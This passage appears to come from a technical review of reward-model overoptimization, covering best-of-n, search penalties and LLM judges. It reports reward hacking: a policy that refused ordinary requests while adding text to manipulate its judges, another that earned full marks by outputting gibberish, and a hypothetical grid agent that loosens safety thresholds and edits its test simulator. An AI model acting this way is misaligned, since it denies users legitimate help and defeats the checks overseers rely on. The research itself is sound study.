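Gao and colleagues also tested the usual KL penalty at several sizes, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score there unchanged. A larger penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalized run early.

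If this holds generally, the penalty can prevent a policy from going past the peak but cannot raise the peak. The researchers warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, which they mostly left at their defaults. For reasons they could not explain, PPO's own limit on each update, which slows the policy's drift, seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

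Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy was not a stronger optimizer. Their 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. However, they compared only two sizes, and neither model could reason about how the reward model worked.

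Gao and colleagues saw similar curves in a second setting, where a model answers questions using web search, but they did not study it in detail. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reused their set-up to test combinations of reward models.

### Verifiers that fail when given more candidates

A year before these experiments, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had seen a learned evaluator fail under a larger search, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a language model on grade-school mathematics, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a verifier to predict which solutions reached the right answer. On test problems, choosing the solution with the highest verifier score helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem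 and then began to fall. The researchers attributed the fall to rare wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The "gold score" here was the correctness of the final answer, so a flawed gold model cannot explain the decline.

Searches that score each step of a solution apply the evaluator many times, which might make them more likely to exploit its errors. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found that lookahead search, the most elaborate search it tested, did worst for a given amount of compute. Lookahead search extends each partial solution by up to three more steps before scoring it. This should make the scores more accurate, but it also multiplies the compute needed, and the comparison does not show whether the extra compute or exploitation of the reward model caused the poor result. Beam search without lookahead lost accuracy on the easier problems but stayed ahead of best-of-n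 on fairly hard ones, because the policy rarely solved those unaided.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a more general reversal with two 7-billion-parameter models. Beam search with a process reward model solved over 20 percent more grade-school problems than plain sampling when each method could produce only one full solution per problem. With 16 solutions per problem, it had fallen behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 percent. On competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 percent.

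These figures make the verifier look worse than it would in use. Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 32 sampled solutions was correct, so plain sampling got credit even though someone who needed one answer would still have to choose. But they also traced the failures step by step in searches guided by a verifier that estimates the chance of eventual success. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches, the policy had at some point produced partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer, and the verifier had ranked them all too low to be kept.

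A search cannot recover once it has discarded every usable partial solution, and a long solution offers many chances to make this error. If each step carries a 5 percent risk of it, a 20-step search keeps a usable partial solution to the end only 36 percent of the time. Joo and Klabjan (2026) derive a general bound of this form in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They assume that scores are noisiest at the early steps, when the answer is furthest away.

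In their experiments, however, beam search compared better with best-of-n at the larger budget. They tested both methods on four sets of mathematics problems, using two small policies and one process reward model. With a budget of 16, beam search was worse in six of the eight comparisons and better in one. With a budget of 64, it was worse in three and better in four. Its accuracy rose between the two budgets in all eight cases. Some of the differences come from test sets of only 30 problems, but none of the results resemble the decline on easy problems seen in 2024. This may be because the reward model was different, or because 64 candidates are too few to cause such a decline.

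### Independent noise does not explain the decline

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a formula for when to stop adding candidates. They suppose that one candidate is correct and that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The scorer makes independent errors with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of n − 1 wrong candidates then gets a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), which outweighs Δ once n exceeds

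1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

This gives between 2 and 3 candidates when Δ equals σ, and about 16 when Δ is 2.33 times σ.

Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, using three policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Beam search with a trained process reward model, choosing among 16 candidates at each step, raised the policies' accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 percentage points compared with no search. When the same search used perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the policy itself, accuracy stayed flat for one policy and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. The researchers stopped at 16 candidates because the searches were so slow, so the experiment doesn't show where the trained model would begin to fail.

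The contrast between the scorers is convincing, but the formula does not explain the losses, since independent errors cannot make selection worse than a random draw. With Δ = σ and 16 candidates, far beyond the formula's limit, the correct candidate is still selected about 26 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick. The losses must come from errors that depend on the response. Perplexity has such errors, because a fluent and predictable step can score well whether or not the reasoning is right.

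Joo and Klabjan's remedy also suggests that similar responses share errors. They kept the reward model and the budget fixed but changed the selection rule to penalize keeping several similar partial solutions. On one set of 500 competition problems, this raised the weaker policy's accuracy from 66.4 to 70.2 percent with a budget of 64.

Some losses occur even when the evaluator makes no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search does badly with an error-free step-by-step evaluator. As a simpler, invented example, suppose every way of finishing partial solution A has a quality of 0.6, while half the ways of finishing B have a quality of 1 and half have 0. An evaluator that exactly predicts average quality gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, so a search that keeps only one of them keeps A and can never reach 1. Best-of-n would find a perfect solution within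 a few draws.

Best-of-n sometimes exploits a learned evaluator's errors more than gradient-based methods do. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) reports experiments with a robot policy and a critic, a learned evaluator that estimates how well an action will turn out. Choosing the best of N actions worked worse as N grew, although the critic's predicted advantage for the chosen action kept rising. No task did better with more than four candidates. Two methods that used the same critic's gradient to make small corrections to the policy's action worked well. The corrections stayed near actions for which the critic had training data, while the best of many independent draws was often an unusual action that the critic overrated. Gradient search over text, with a thousand unrestricted rounds, ends up far from the training data, so the type of method is a poor guide to where the search will end up,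 which is what matters.

### Whether best-of-n results predict reinforcement learning

Best-of-n needs no training, so it would be a convenient way to test a reward model before reinforcement learning if the results carried over. In a limiting case, best-of-n matches the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for, which is encouraging. But *Best-of-n through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that this theoretical result assumes access to the exact reward, so it doesn't cover reward models that make mistakes.

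The two optimizers also use different properties of the scores. Best-of-n uses only their order, whereas reinforcement learning updates depend on the gaps between them, so small gaps can make learning slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time reinforcement learning needs to achieve a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses.

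Suppose a policy almost always gives one of two responses, equally often, and a reward model scores the better one 0.51 and the worse one 0.50. Best-of-n picks the better response whenever it appears among the draws. In reinforcement learning, the reward variance is 10,000 times smaller than with a gap of 1, so the lower bound on training time is about 22 times larger. Rescaling all the scores may not help, because the rest of the score range may be taken up by responses that this policy rarely gives. Another policy might give those responses often and learn quickly from the same reward model.

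A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy with higher variance could even give better results than training on the true reward. Their strictest theorems assume exact gradients and simplified policies with a separate adjustable weight for every response. The results also concern how fast a policy learns, and don't show how far its gold score falls after it peaks.

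Tests of reward-model benchmarks provide similar but less clear evidence. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on picking the one correct response out of four. The scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results, as expected, since the test is itself a small best-of-n problem. They predicted PPO results less reliably. The policy could end up much worse if the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, so picking the reward model with the highest benchmark score did not guarantee a good policy. Razin and colleagues' theory is one possible explanation, since the reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

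A newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), does not show the same difference. It tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their best-of-n results and 0.37 with their PPO results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which is too few to distinguish the correlations from each other or from zero.

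The choice of measure can also change how well an optimizer appears to perform. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is close to optimal when the goal is to beat a rival policy's responses as often as possible. Earlier theory had shown that it is suboptimal when the goal is the highest average reward. An experiment that compares optimizers by win rate may therefore favour best-of-n more than one that compares average gold scores.

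### Training a policy and reweighting a pool

Researchers sometimes replace reinforcement learning with tilting, which needs less compute and no training. Tilting approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty by giving each response in a sampled pool the weight exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the size of the penalty. Lowering β makes the optimization stronger.

Such a procedure can only redistribute weight among responses that the starting policy has already produced. With a pool of 600 different samples, it can at most put all the weight on one of them, which is log 600, or about 6.4 nats, from the evenly weighted pool. The invented reinforcement-learning curve above peaks at 55 nats. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with newer models, including a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and found that one scaling law closely fitted both best-of-n and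 policy tilting. This is good evidence about methods that select from or reweight the starting policy's outputs, but much weaker evidence about PPO, which keeps generating new responses as the policy changes.

This difference matters more for some tasks than others. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared policies at different stages of reinforcement learning by the best score among N samples. Training raised that score at every N, though less at large N. Extrapolating from fitted lines, the researchers estimated that an early version of the policy would need between a million and 100 million samples to match later ones. They cite earlier work on mathematics in which 100 to 1,000 samples were enough. The larger figures are long extrapolations, but they suggest that training sometimes reaches outputs that no practical amount of sampling would find.

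Reinforcement learning can also worsen the pool of samples that best-of-n selects from. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) starts from the finding that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lowers best-of-n quality at large n, and proposes training directly for the best score among several samples. A best-of-n test on the starting policy therefore examines a different pool from the trained policy's, and the evaluator may make different mistakes on the trained policy's samples.

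A policy in training also receives the evaluator's scores thousands of times, and each batch can build on whatever raised the scores in the previous one. The starting policy has had no such feedback, so its samples contain an exploit only by chance. Wang and colleagues arrange the known exploits by what the policy takes advantage of: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the judge's biases, and finally the tests and tools through which the evaluator observes the work. Gao and colleagues warned that deliberate manipulation of the evaluator might break their scaling laws, perhaps through an abrupt change in behaviour. A curve fitted before a policy learns to rewrite its own tests cannot predict the gold score afterwards.

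## The view that the search should be limited to what the evaluator can bear

If an evaluator works under a mild search and fails under a strong one, the simplest remedy is to keep the search mild. On this view, every evaluator's scores are useful up to some amount of optimization, and a developer should find that limit and stop there. The researchers who kept the 100-step image sampler and discarded its energy made much the same choice. With this approach, the evaluator doesn't have to be accurate everywhere or be retrained.

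### Why a weak optimizer can be safer

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case for a limit. It compares an agent that acts without any information with one that knows its environment and picks the policy whose outcomes get the highest proxy score. For example, a robot run by an untrained network falls over and does no further harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary score would rearrange the world to raise that score.

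They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V, set somewhere between these two cases. To stay above V under full optimization, the proxy must carry at least

(1/a) · D(V‖v)

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here v is slightly above the value reached by maximizing an arbitrary score, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The number a is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, taken for the outcome where this chance is highest. With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 billion bits, and a comparison between two responses supplies at most one. The factor 1/a appears because the agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify a great many alternatives.

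Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on preventing outages and passing simulation tests. A weak agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a capable one could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and then edit the simulator so that the tests still pass.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can be useful. However few bits the designer supplies, some combination of proxy and optimization strength does better than acting without information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't specify the limit for a proxy that a developer already has. The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an evaluator cannot generalize from one to another. An extension allows perfect generalization within clusters of similar outcomes, but none between clusters.

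### How the limit depends on the data

An evaluator trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Aouad and colleagues work out how much more in a simple model. Each possible response has a gold score drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability p. The developer has M pairwise comparisons and may move the policy K nats from a starting policy that ignores quality. The average gain in gold score is then at most

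σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The half of the proof that concerns K uses the general inequality that the new policy's average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of exp(f). Let f be t times the amount by which the gold score exceeds its mean. The starting policy's choices don't depend on quality, so this excess follows a bell curve and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives the earlier bound on the new policy's average excess, K/t + tσ²/2, which is σ√(2K) at its tightest.

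The other half concerns M. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses. For any other response, the best estimate of the gold score is still the mean, so choosing it gains nothing on average. Any gain must come from responses that are both in the data and candidates for the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even a policy given their exact gold scores could do no better than pick the highest. If Z is the excess of that highest score over the mean, or zero if no candidate beats the mean, the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

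Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of these responses at random and picks the highest-ranked. For large K and M, it gains about σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is smaller than the bound by a factor of at most about √2. The same result holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, if there are enough of them.

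In practice, the budget K should grow like log M. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of samples worth drawing grows at most in proportion to M, and in the construction only in proportion to √M. With ten times as much data, between three and ten times as many samples are worth drawing. The gain grows much more slowly, like √(log M). Raising M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, or 1.4 times. Doubling the gain from there would take about 8 × 10^21 comparisons.

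The theorem predicts that the expected gold score levels off as the budget grows but never falls, because the proxy in the construction is the best possible estimate of each gold score from the data. A reward model that overoptimizes must therefore be estimating gold scores less accurately than its data allow. In Marklund and colleagues' model, by contrast, the agent can end up worse off by moving, because acting without information is already better than reaching an arbitrary outcome.

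### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. They trained proxies from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold score, and fitted curves to these peak scores.

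For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Returns to data clearly diminish very fast. The square root is harder to establish, because log M only doubles over the whole range and the two logarithmic curves have nearly the same shape. With a third of the labels flipped, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies better, by a small but statistically significant margin.

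The experiment tests how high the peak is, not the rule for where to stop. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the theoretical limit is 13.3 nats, while 8,192 samples reach only 8.0. A much smaller p would bring the limit within range, but p is a stylized quantity that nobody has measured. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest was far more varied as well as bigger.

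The theory's assumptions differ from practice in several ways. It assumes that scores are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize. It also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but the gold scores for all four prompts examined were skewed towards low values. The developer must choose the pairs without regard to their scores, which rules out labelling whatever an optimizer has just found. The experiment used best-of-n and reweighting of a sampled pool, and did not train a policy.

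### Finding the peak

A developer still needs an actual number at which to stop. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calculate it from a sample of responses that have both proxy and gold scores. Let g(u) be the average gold score of responses at percentile u of the proxy score, with u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n picks percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so the average gold score stops rising where

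∫ g(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation for n. In a simulation where the proxy was exactly right except for the top 5 percent of responses, which it ranked in reverse, a tuned search gained about 10 percent over ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples.

Khalaf and colleagues state that the average gold score has at most one peak or trough in n for any gold score, which is too general. If the gold score at percentile u is g(u) = 0.8u − u^10 + 0.9u^100, the average is 0.40 at n = 3, falls to 0.23 at n = 30 and rises to 0.63 at n = 1,000, so a developer who stopped at the first peak would miss a much better result. The claim holds when g rises up to some percentile and falls after it, which is the usual picture of overoptimization.

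The calculation also needs gold scores at least once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking them from a language-model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use, but these are also learned evaluators with limits. At n = 1,000, about 95 percent of best-of-n's picks come from the top 0.3 percent of responses, so the calibration sample has to include enough of these top-scoring responses.

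### Tempering the choice

Instead of drawing fewer candidates, a developer can make the final choice less greedy. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, draw n responses and pick response i with probability

exp(r_i/λ) / Σ exp(r_j/λ)

where λ is called the temperature. Suppose three candidates have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. At λ = 0.1, their chances are 73, 27 and nearly 0 percent, and at λ = 1 they are 42, 38 and 19 percent. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random draw.

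If scores lie between 0 and 1, the search can make a response at most e^(1/λ) times as likely as before, or 148 times at λ = 0.2, however many candidates it draws. As the number of candidates n grows, the outputs approach the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for, and their divergence from that policy is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. This bound is about 37/n at λ = 0.2 but 120 million/n at λ = 0.05, so it is of little use when the choice is nearly greedy.

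*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* reports that soft selection reduced overoptimization when the reward model was weak. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on robot policies with 75 candidates. The unaided policy completed 43.8 percent of its tasks safely. The better temperatures raised that figure by 8 to 9 points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No temperature was best on both measures of safety for every type of verifier error, and the paper describes the method as a modest mitigation.

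Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, designed a more cautious rule with a stronger guarantee. The guarantee depends on how well the starting policy covers a better target policy. The coverage number C measures this by averaging, over the target's responses, how many times likelier each response is under the target than under the starting policy. If the starting policy answers correctly once in ten draws, a target that keeps only the correct answers has C = 10.

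Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most

C/N + √(N·ε²)

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good response, and the second is the risk of picking one that the reward model overrates. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the second term is 1, which is the whole range of the score.

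Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method samples responses with weights proportional to how far their scores exceed a cutoff, and gives zero weight to those that fall short. Because the weights grow linearly rather than exponentially, a rare response with an excellent score stays fairly rare. The method guarantees a shortfall of about √(C·ε²), or 0.03 in the example, however large N gets. No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a quarter of that. But to get this method's guarantee, the developer has to set the strength of the pessimism from C and ε, which may both be unknown.

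In their experiments with up to 8,192 samples, the benefit of pessimism depended on the reward model. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered one policy's accuracy by 5.6 percent, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1 percent and the pessimistic method gained 12.4 percent. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favours pessimism because the researchers tuned its strength but left N fixed. They suspect that best-of-n is already close to optimal on tasks with only right and wrong answers.

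### Penalties for leaving the data

The same idea applies to reinforcement learning, where the usual restraint is a KL penalty. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty worked no better than stopping early. KL divergence is poor at detecting when a rare response becomes common. If a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, while the chi-squared divergence, which equals the policy's C minus 1, is about 100.

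Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on the chi-squared divergence, χ². Suppose the proxy and gold scores have a correlation of ρ on the starting policy's behaviour, and measure each gain in standard deviations. Then

gold gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ

For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) when responses almost never repeat. With ρ = 0.8 and bell-curve scores on a single prompt, the guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.45 standard deviations with five or six samples and disappears beyond 21. If the proxy's errors are independent noise, however, the true gain keeps rising and reaches 2.6 standard deviations at 1,000 samples. A limit that protects against every possible pattern of error is therefore far too strict when the errors are harmless.

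Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the situations that policies reach instead of the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions stayed close to the starting policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

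The table gives the median true score over five runs for policies trained in five settings, using a proxy score alone or with various penalties. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Setting | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
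| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalties prevented disaster in every setting. For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty, scoring 16.94 against 16.81. The researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true score, which a developer would not have in practice.

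A penalty can also depend on the evaluator's own training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a reward model that also predicts the next token of the responses it was trained on. They call a response supported if every token in it is possible according to this predictor. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of comparisons for supported responses but only 58.1 percent for unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. During reinforcement learning, their method assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaves other values unchanged.

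The gold score kept rising under this method with proxies of three sizes, while most of the alternatives eventually overoptimized. It rose even at KL divergences where the gold score of policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to fall. Distance from the starting policy is therefore a crude guide to where a reward model is reliable. The method cannot correct the reward model's errors on supported responses, and a new kind of prompt may have no supported responses.

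*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n. Its method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and lowers the score of any response for which the prediction fails. The paper criticizes Huang and colleagues' method as too conservative because it rejects better responses that are only slightly unusual. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy kept rising with n under the new method but declined under ordinary best-of-n.

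### Who controls the search, and what a limit costs

A limit works only if the person who sets it also controls the search. A company that trains its own policy against its own reward model has that control, but a developer who publishes a reward model does not, since anyone can download the weights and run a search of any strength, as Kwa and colleagues did with Starling. The policy may also do some of the searching itself. A reasoning model that drafts and rejects several answers before giving one is running a search that neither n nor the KL divergence from its starting point measures.

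Defenders of limits can reply that the limit need not depend on the user's good behaviour. Dai and colleagues' reward model includes a record of what its training data looked like, so a published evaluator could come with a warning for responses outside its range. The warning would help users who want reliable scores, but it would not stop someone who ignores it or a search that has learned to avoid triggering it.

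The other objection is that limiting the search also limits improvement. In the pandemic setting, the best penalized policy achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true score did. A limit set for one optimizer can also prevent another from making gains that the same evaluator would support. In the 2022 experiments, for example, a KL budget set at the peak for best-of-n would have stopped reinforcement learning well before its own, higher peak. Marklund and colleagues accept that limits reduce what an AI system can achieve, and call for ways to reduce the risk without that loss.

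Part of this loss is unavoidable for anyone with the same data. In Aouad and colleagues' model, raising the budget above log(1 + 2pM) brings no improvement, because the comparisons do not contain the information needed to choose better. Optimizing too little is also a much smaller mistake than optimizing too much. In the traffic simulation, a policy that never moved from its starting point would have missed an improvement of 1.35, while optimizing without a penalty lost 55. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore has good reason to stop well before it.

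But the limit rises slowly. Under the same law, ten times as many comparisons raise it by at most 2.3 nats of optimization. If optimizers improve faster than the limit rises, a developer who respects it will have to leave more and more of the optimizers' strength unused.

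## The view that a better evaluator is enough

A developer can also raise the limit itself by building an evaluator that makes fewer mistakes. The argument for relying on this is based on scaling. Most evaluators are now language models, which become more accurate smoothly and fairly predictably as they gain parameters, training data and time to reason. If evaluators' errors under a strong search shrink just as smoothly, developers don't need to train them specifically against exploits, because the advances that strengthen the optimizers will also strengthen the evaluators.

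The errors of reward models on held-out data shrink predictably with scale. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that validation loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters and in training compute, so each doubling removes about the same fraction of the loss. But validation data come from a fixed set of responses, and the argument also assumes that an evaluator with low validation loss will remain accurate when an optimizer searches for responses it scores highly.

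### Size and data in the 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues provided the best early evidence for this view. They kept the policy and the training data the same and varied only the size of the reward model. Both coefficients in the best-of-n formula changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. These trends let them predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size.

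A fall in β matters much more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. With the invented coefficients from the earlier comparison of the two optimizers, lowering each β by 10% raises the best-of-n peak from 0.60 to 0.67 and moves it from 4 to 4.9 nats. The peak for reinforcement learning rises from 0.74 to 0.93 and moves from 55 to 106 nats. If the formula holds, a slightly better reward model supports a much longer training run.

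More data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference, while four times as many comparisons helped a lot, so the problem with the small datasets was too little information, not too little training. Larger reward models generally improved faster beyond 2,000 comparisons, but they did not need much less data to start improving. The researchers warn that this last result contradicts some of their other internal findings.

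They also hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. If so, developers could estimate robustness from a test set, which would make the approach practical. They compared validation loss with the gold score of best-of-1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for the hypothesis. Best-of-1,000 is a fairly mild search, so even strong evidence from it would not show whether the hypothesis holds under reinforcement learning.

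A larger policy did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, whether the reward model had 12 million or 3 billion parameters. This finding also supports the view, since it suggests that an evaluator need not grow just because the policy does.

The gold model was a large reward model of the same design as the proxies, so a proxy also became more like the gold model as it grew. Some of the improvement from size may reflect this similarity and would not appear if human readers were the standard. Adding data alone is also a slow way to improve a reward model, if the gain really grows only with the square root of log M.

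### Larger judges and judges that reason

Larger judges also help when they supply the reward for training, a role in which researchers call them generative reward models. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against judges of several sizes and rated the resulting stories with Elo scores, a scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. With judges that answered without reasoning first, the policy's peak rating was 1,488 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 for 8 billion and 1,719 for 14 billion, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. The gains from size were less regular with judges that reasoned first, for which the peak rating was 1,507 at 8 billion parameters and 1,451 at 14 billion.

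In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. They then trained three policies against the smaller judges. When the judges scored without reasoning, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores dropped sharply. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the drop, but none prevented it.

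Training against judges that reasoned before scoring raised the gold score, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast. But Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policy had learned to manipulate its judge. It declined ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to rate the refusal as right. This also worked on the gold judge, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against it. One policy trained this way, with 8 billion parameters, beat the baseline system in about 90 percent of the creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor GPT-4.1 had supplied any reward during that policy's training.

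This result counts against the argument from size, because a policy with 8 billion parameters, trained against a judge with 4 billion, found outputs that deceived much stronger judges. It also shows that a rising gold score does not reliably mean better outputs when the gold standard is itself a judge. A small judge that imitates the gold judge well may also copy its weaknesses, and the policy can then exploit those weaknesses in both judges.

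### Test accuracy and training results

Several studies show that a more accurate evaluator can be a worse optimization target. Raychev and colleagues found this when they compared reasoning judges to judges that answered immediately, and again within the training of a single reasoning judge. That judge agreed with the gold labels on 79.2 percent of a fixed set of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3 percent after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

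Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a more dramatic reversal with verifiers for mathematics. Their verifiers had an easier task than most judges because they were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and the verifier rechecked those the program rejected. After the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier for this task, it recognized 62 percent of the correct answers that the program had missed, up from 49 percent, and the answers it accepted were more often correct.

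After about 450 iterations of reinforcement learning, the policy learned to earn full marks from the fine-tuned verifier by outputting a single bracket or a long string of gibberish. Its best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 reached by training with the rule-based program alone. Training with the original, less accurate verifier had reached 57.3.

Part of the explanation is that judges learn from one set of answers and then grade another. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares judges trained on answers from a weaker model, a stronger model or the policy's own model. All of them improved on validation data from the same source as their training data, but the judges trained on other models' answers did not improve results on the final task.

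In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a judge's high agreement with the gold judge was a poor guide to how policies trained against it would perform. They trained two 4-billion-parameter judges with reinforcement learning, one of which had first learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning. That judge reached an agreement of 85.9 out of 100, and the other reached 85.1. Policies trained against the judge without the copied reasoning lost gold score in the familiar way, while those trained against the other judge kept gaining it. The agreement of a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason rose to 89.7 when it was given detailed grading criteria from the gold judge. This was slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.3, but policies still exploited it.

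Raychev and colleagues found that judges trained better policies without reasoning, which conflicts less with Liu and colleagues' results than it seems to. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges learned only from whether their verdicts were right. A judge trained that way also failed in Liu and colleagues' study, because it had no reasoning to copy. In both studies, the more successful judges also worked the same way as the gold model, which answered immediately in Raychev and colleagues' study and reasoned first in Liu and colleagues'. Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences may explain part of their result, but they have not tested this. When they asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges won 42, which is close to even.

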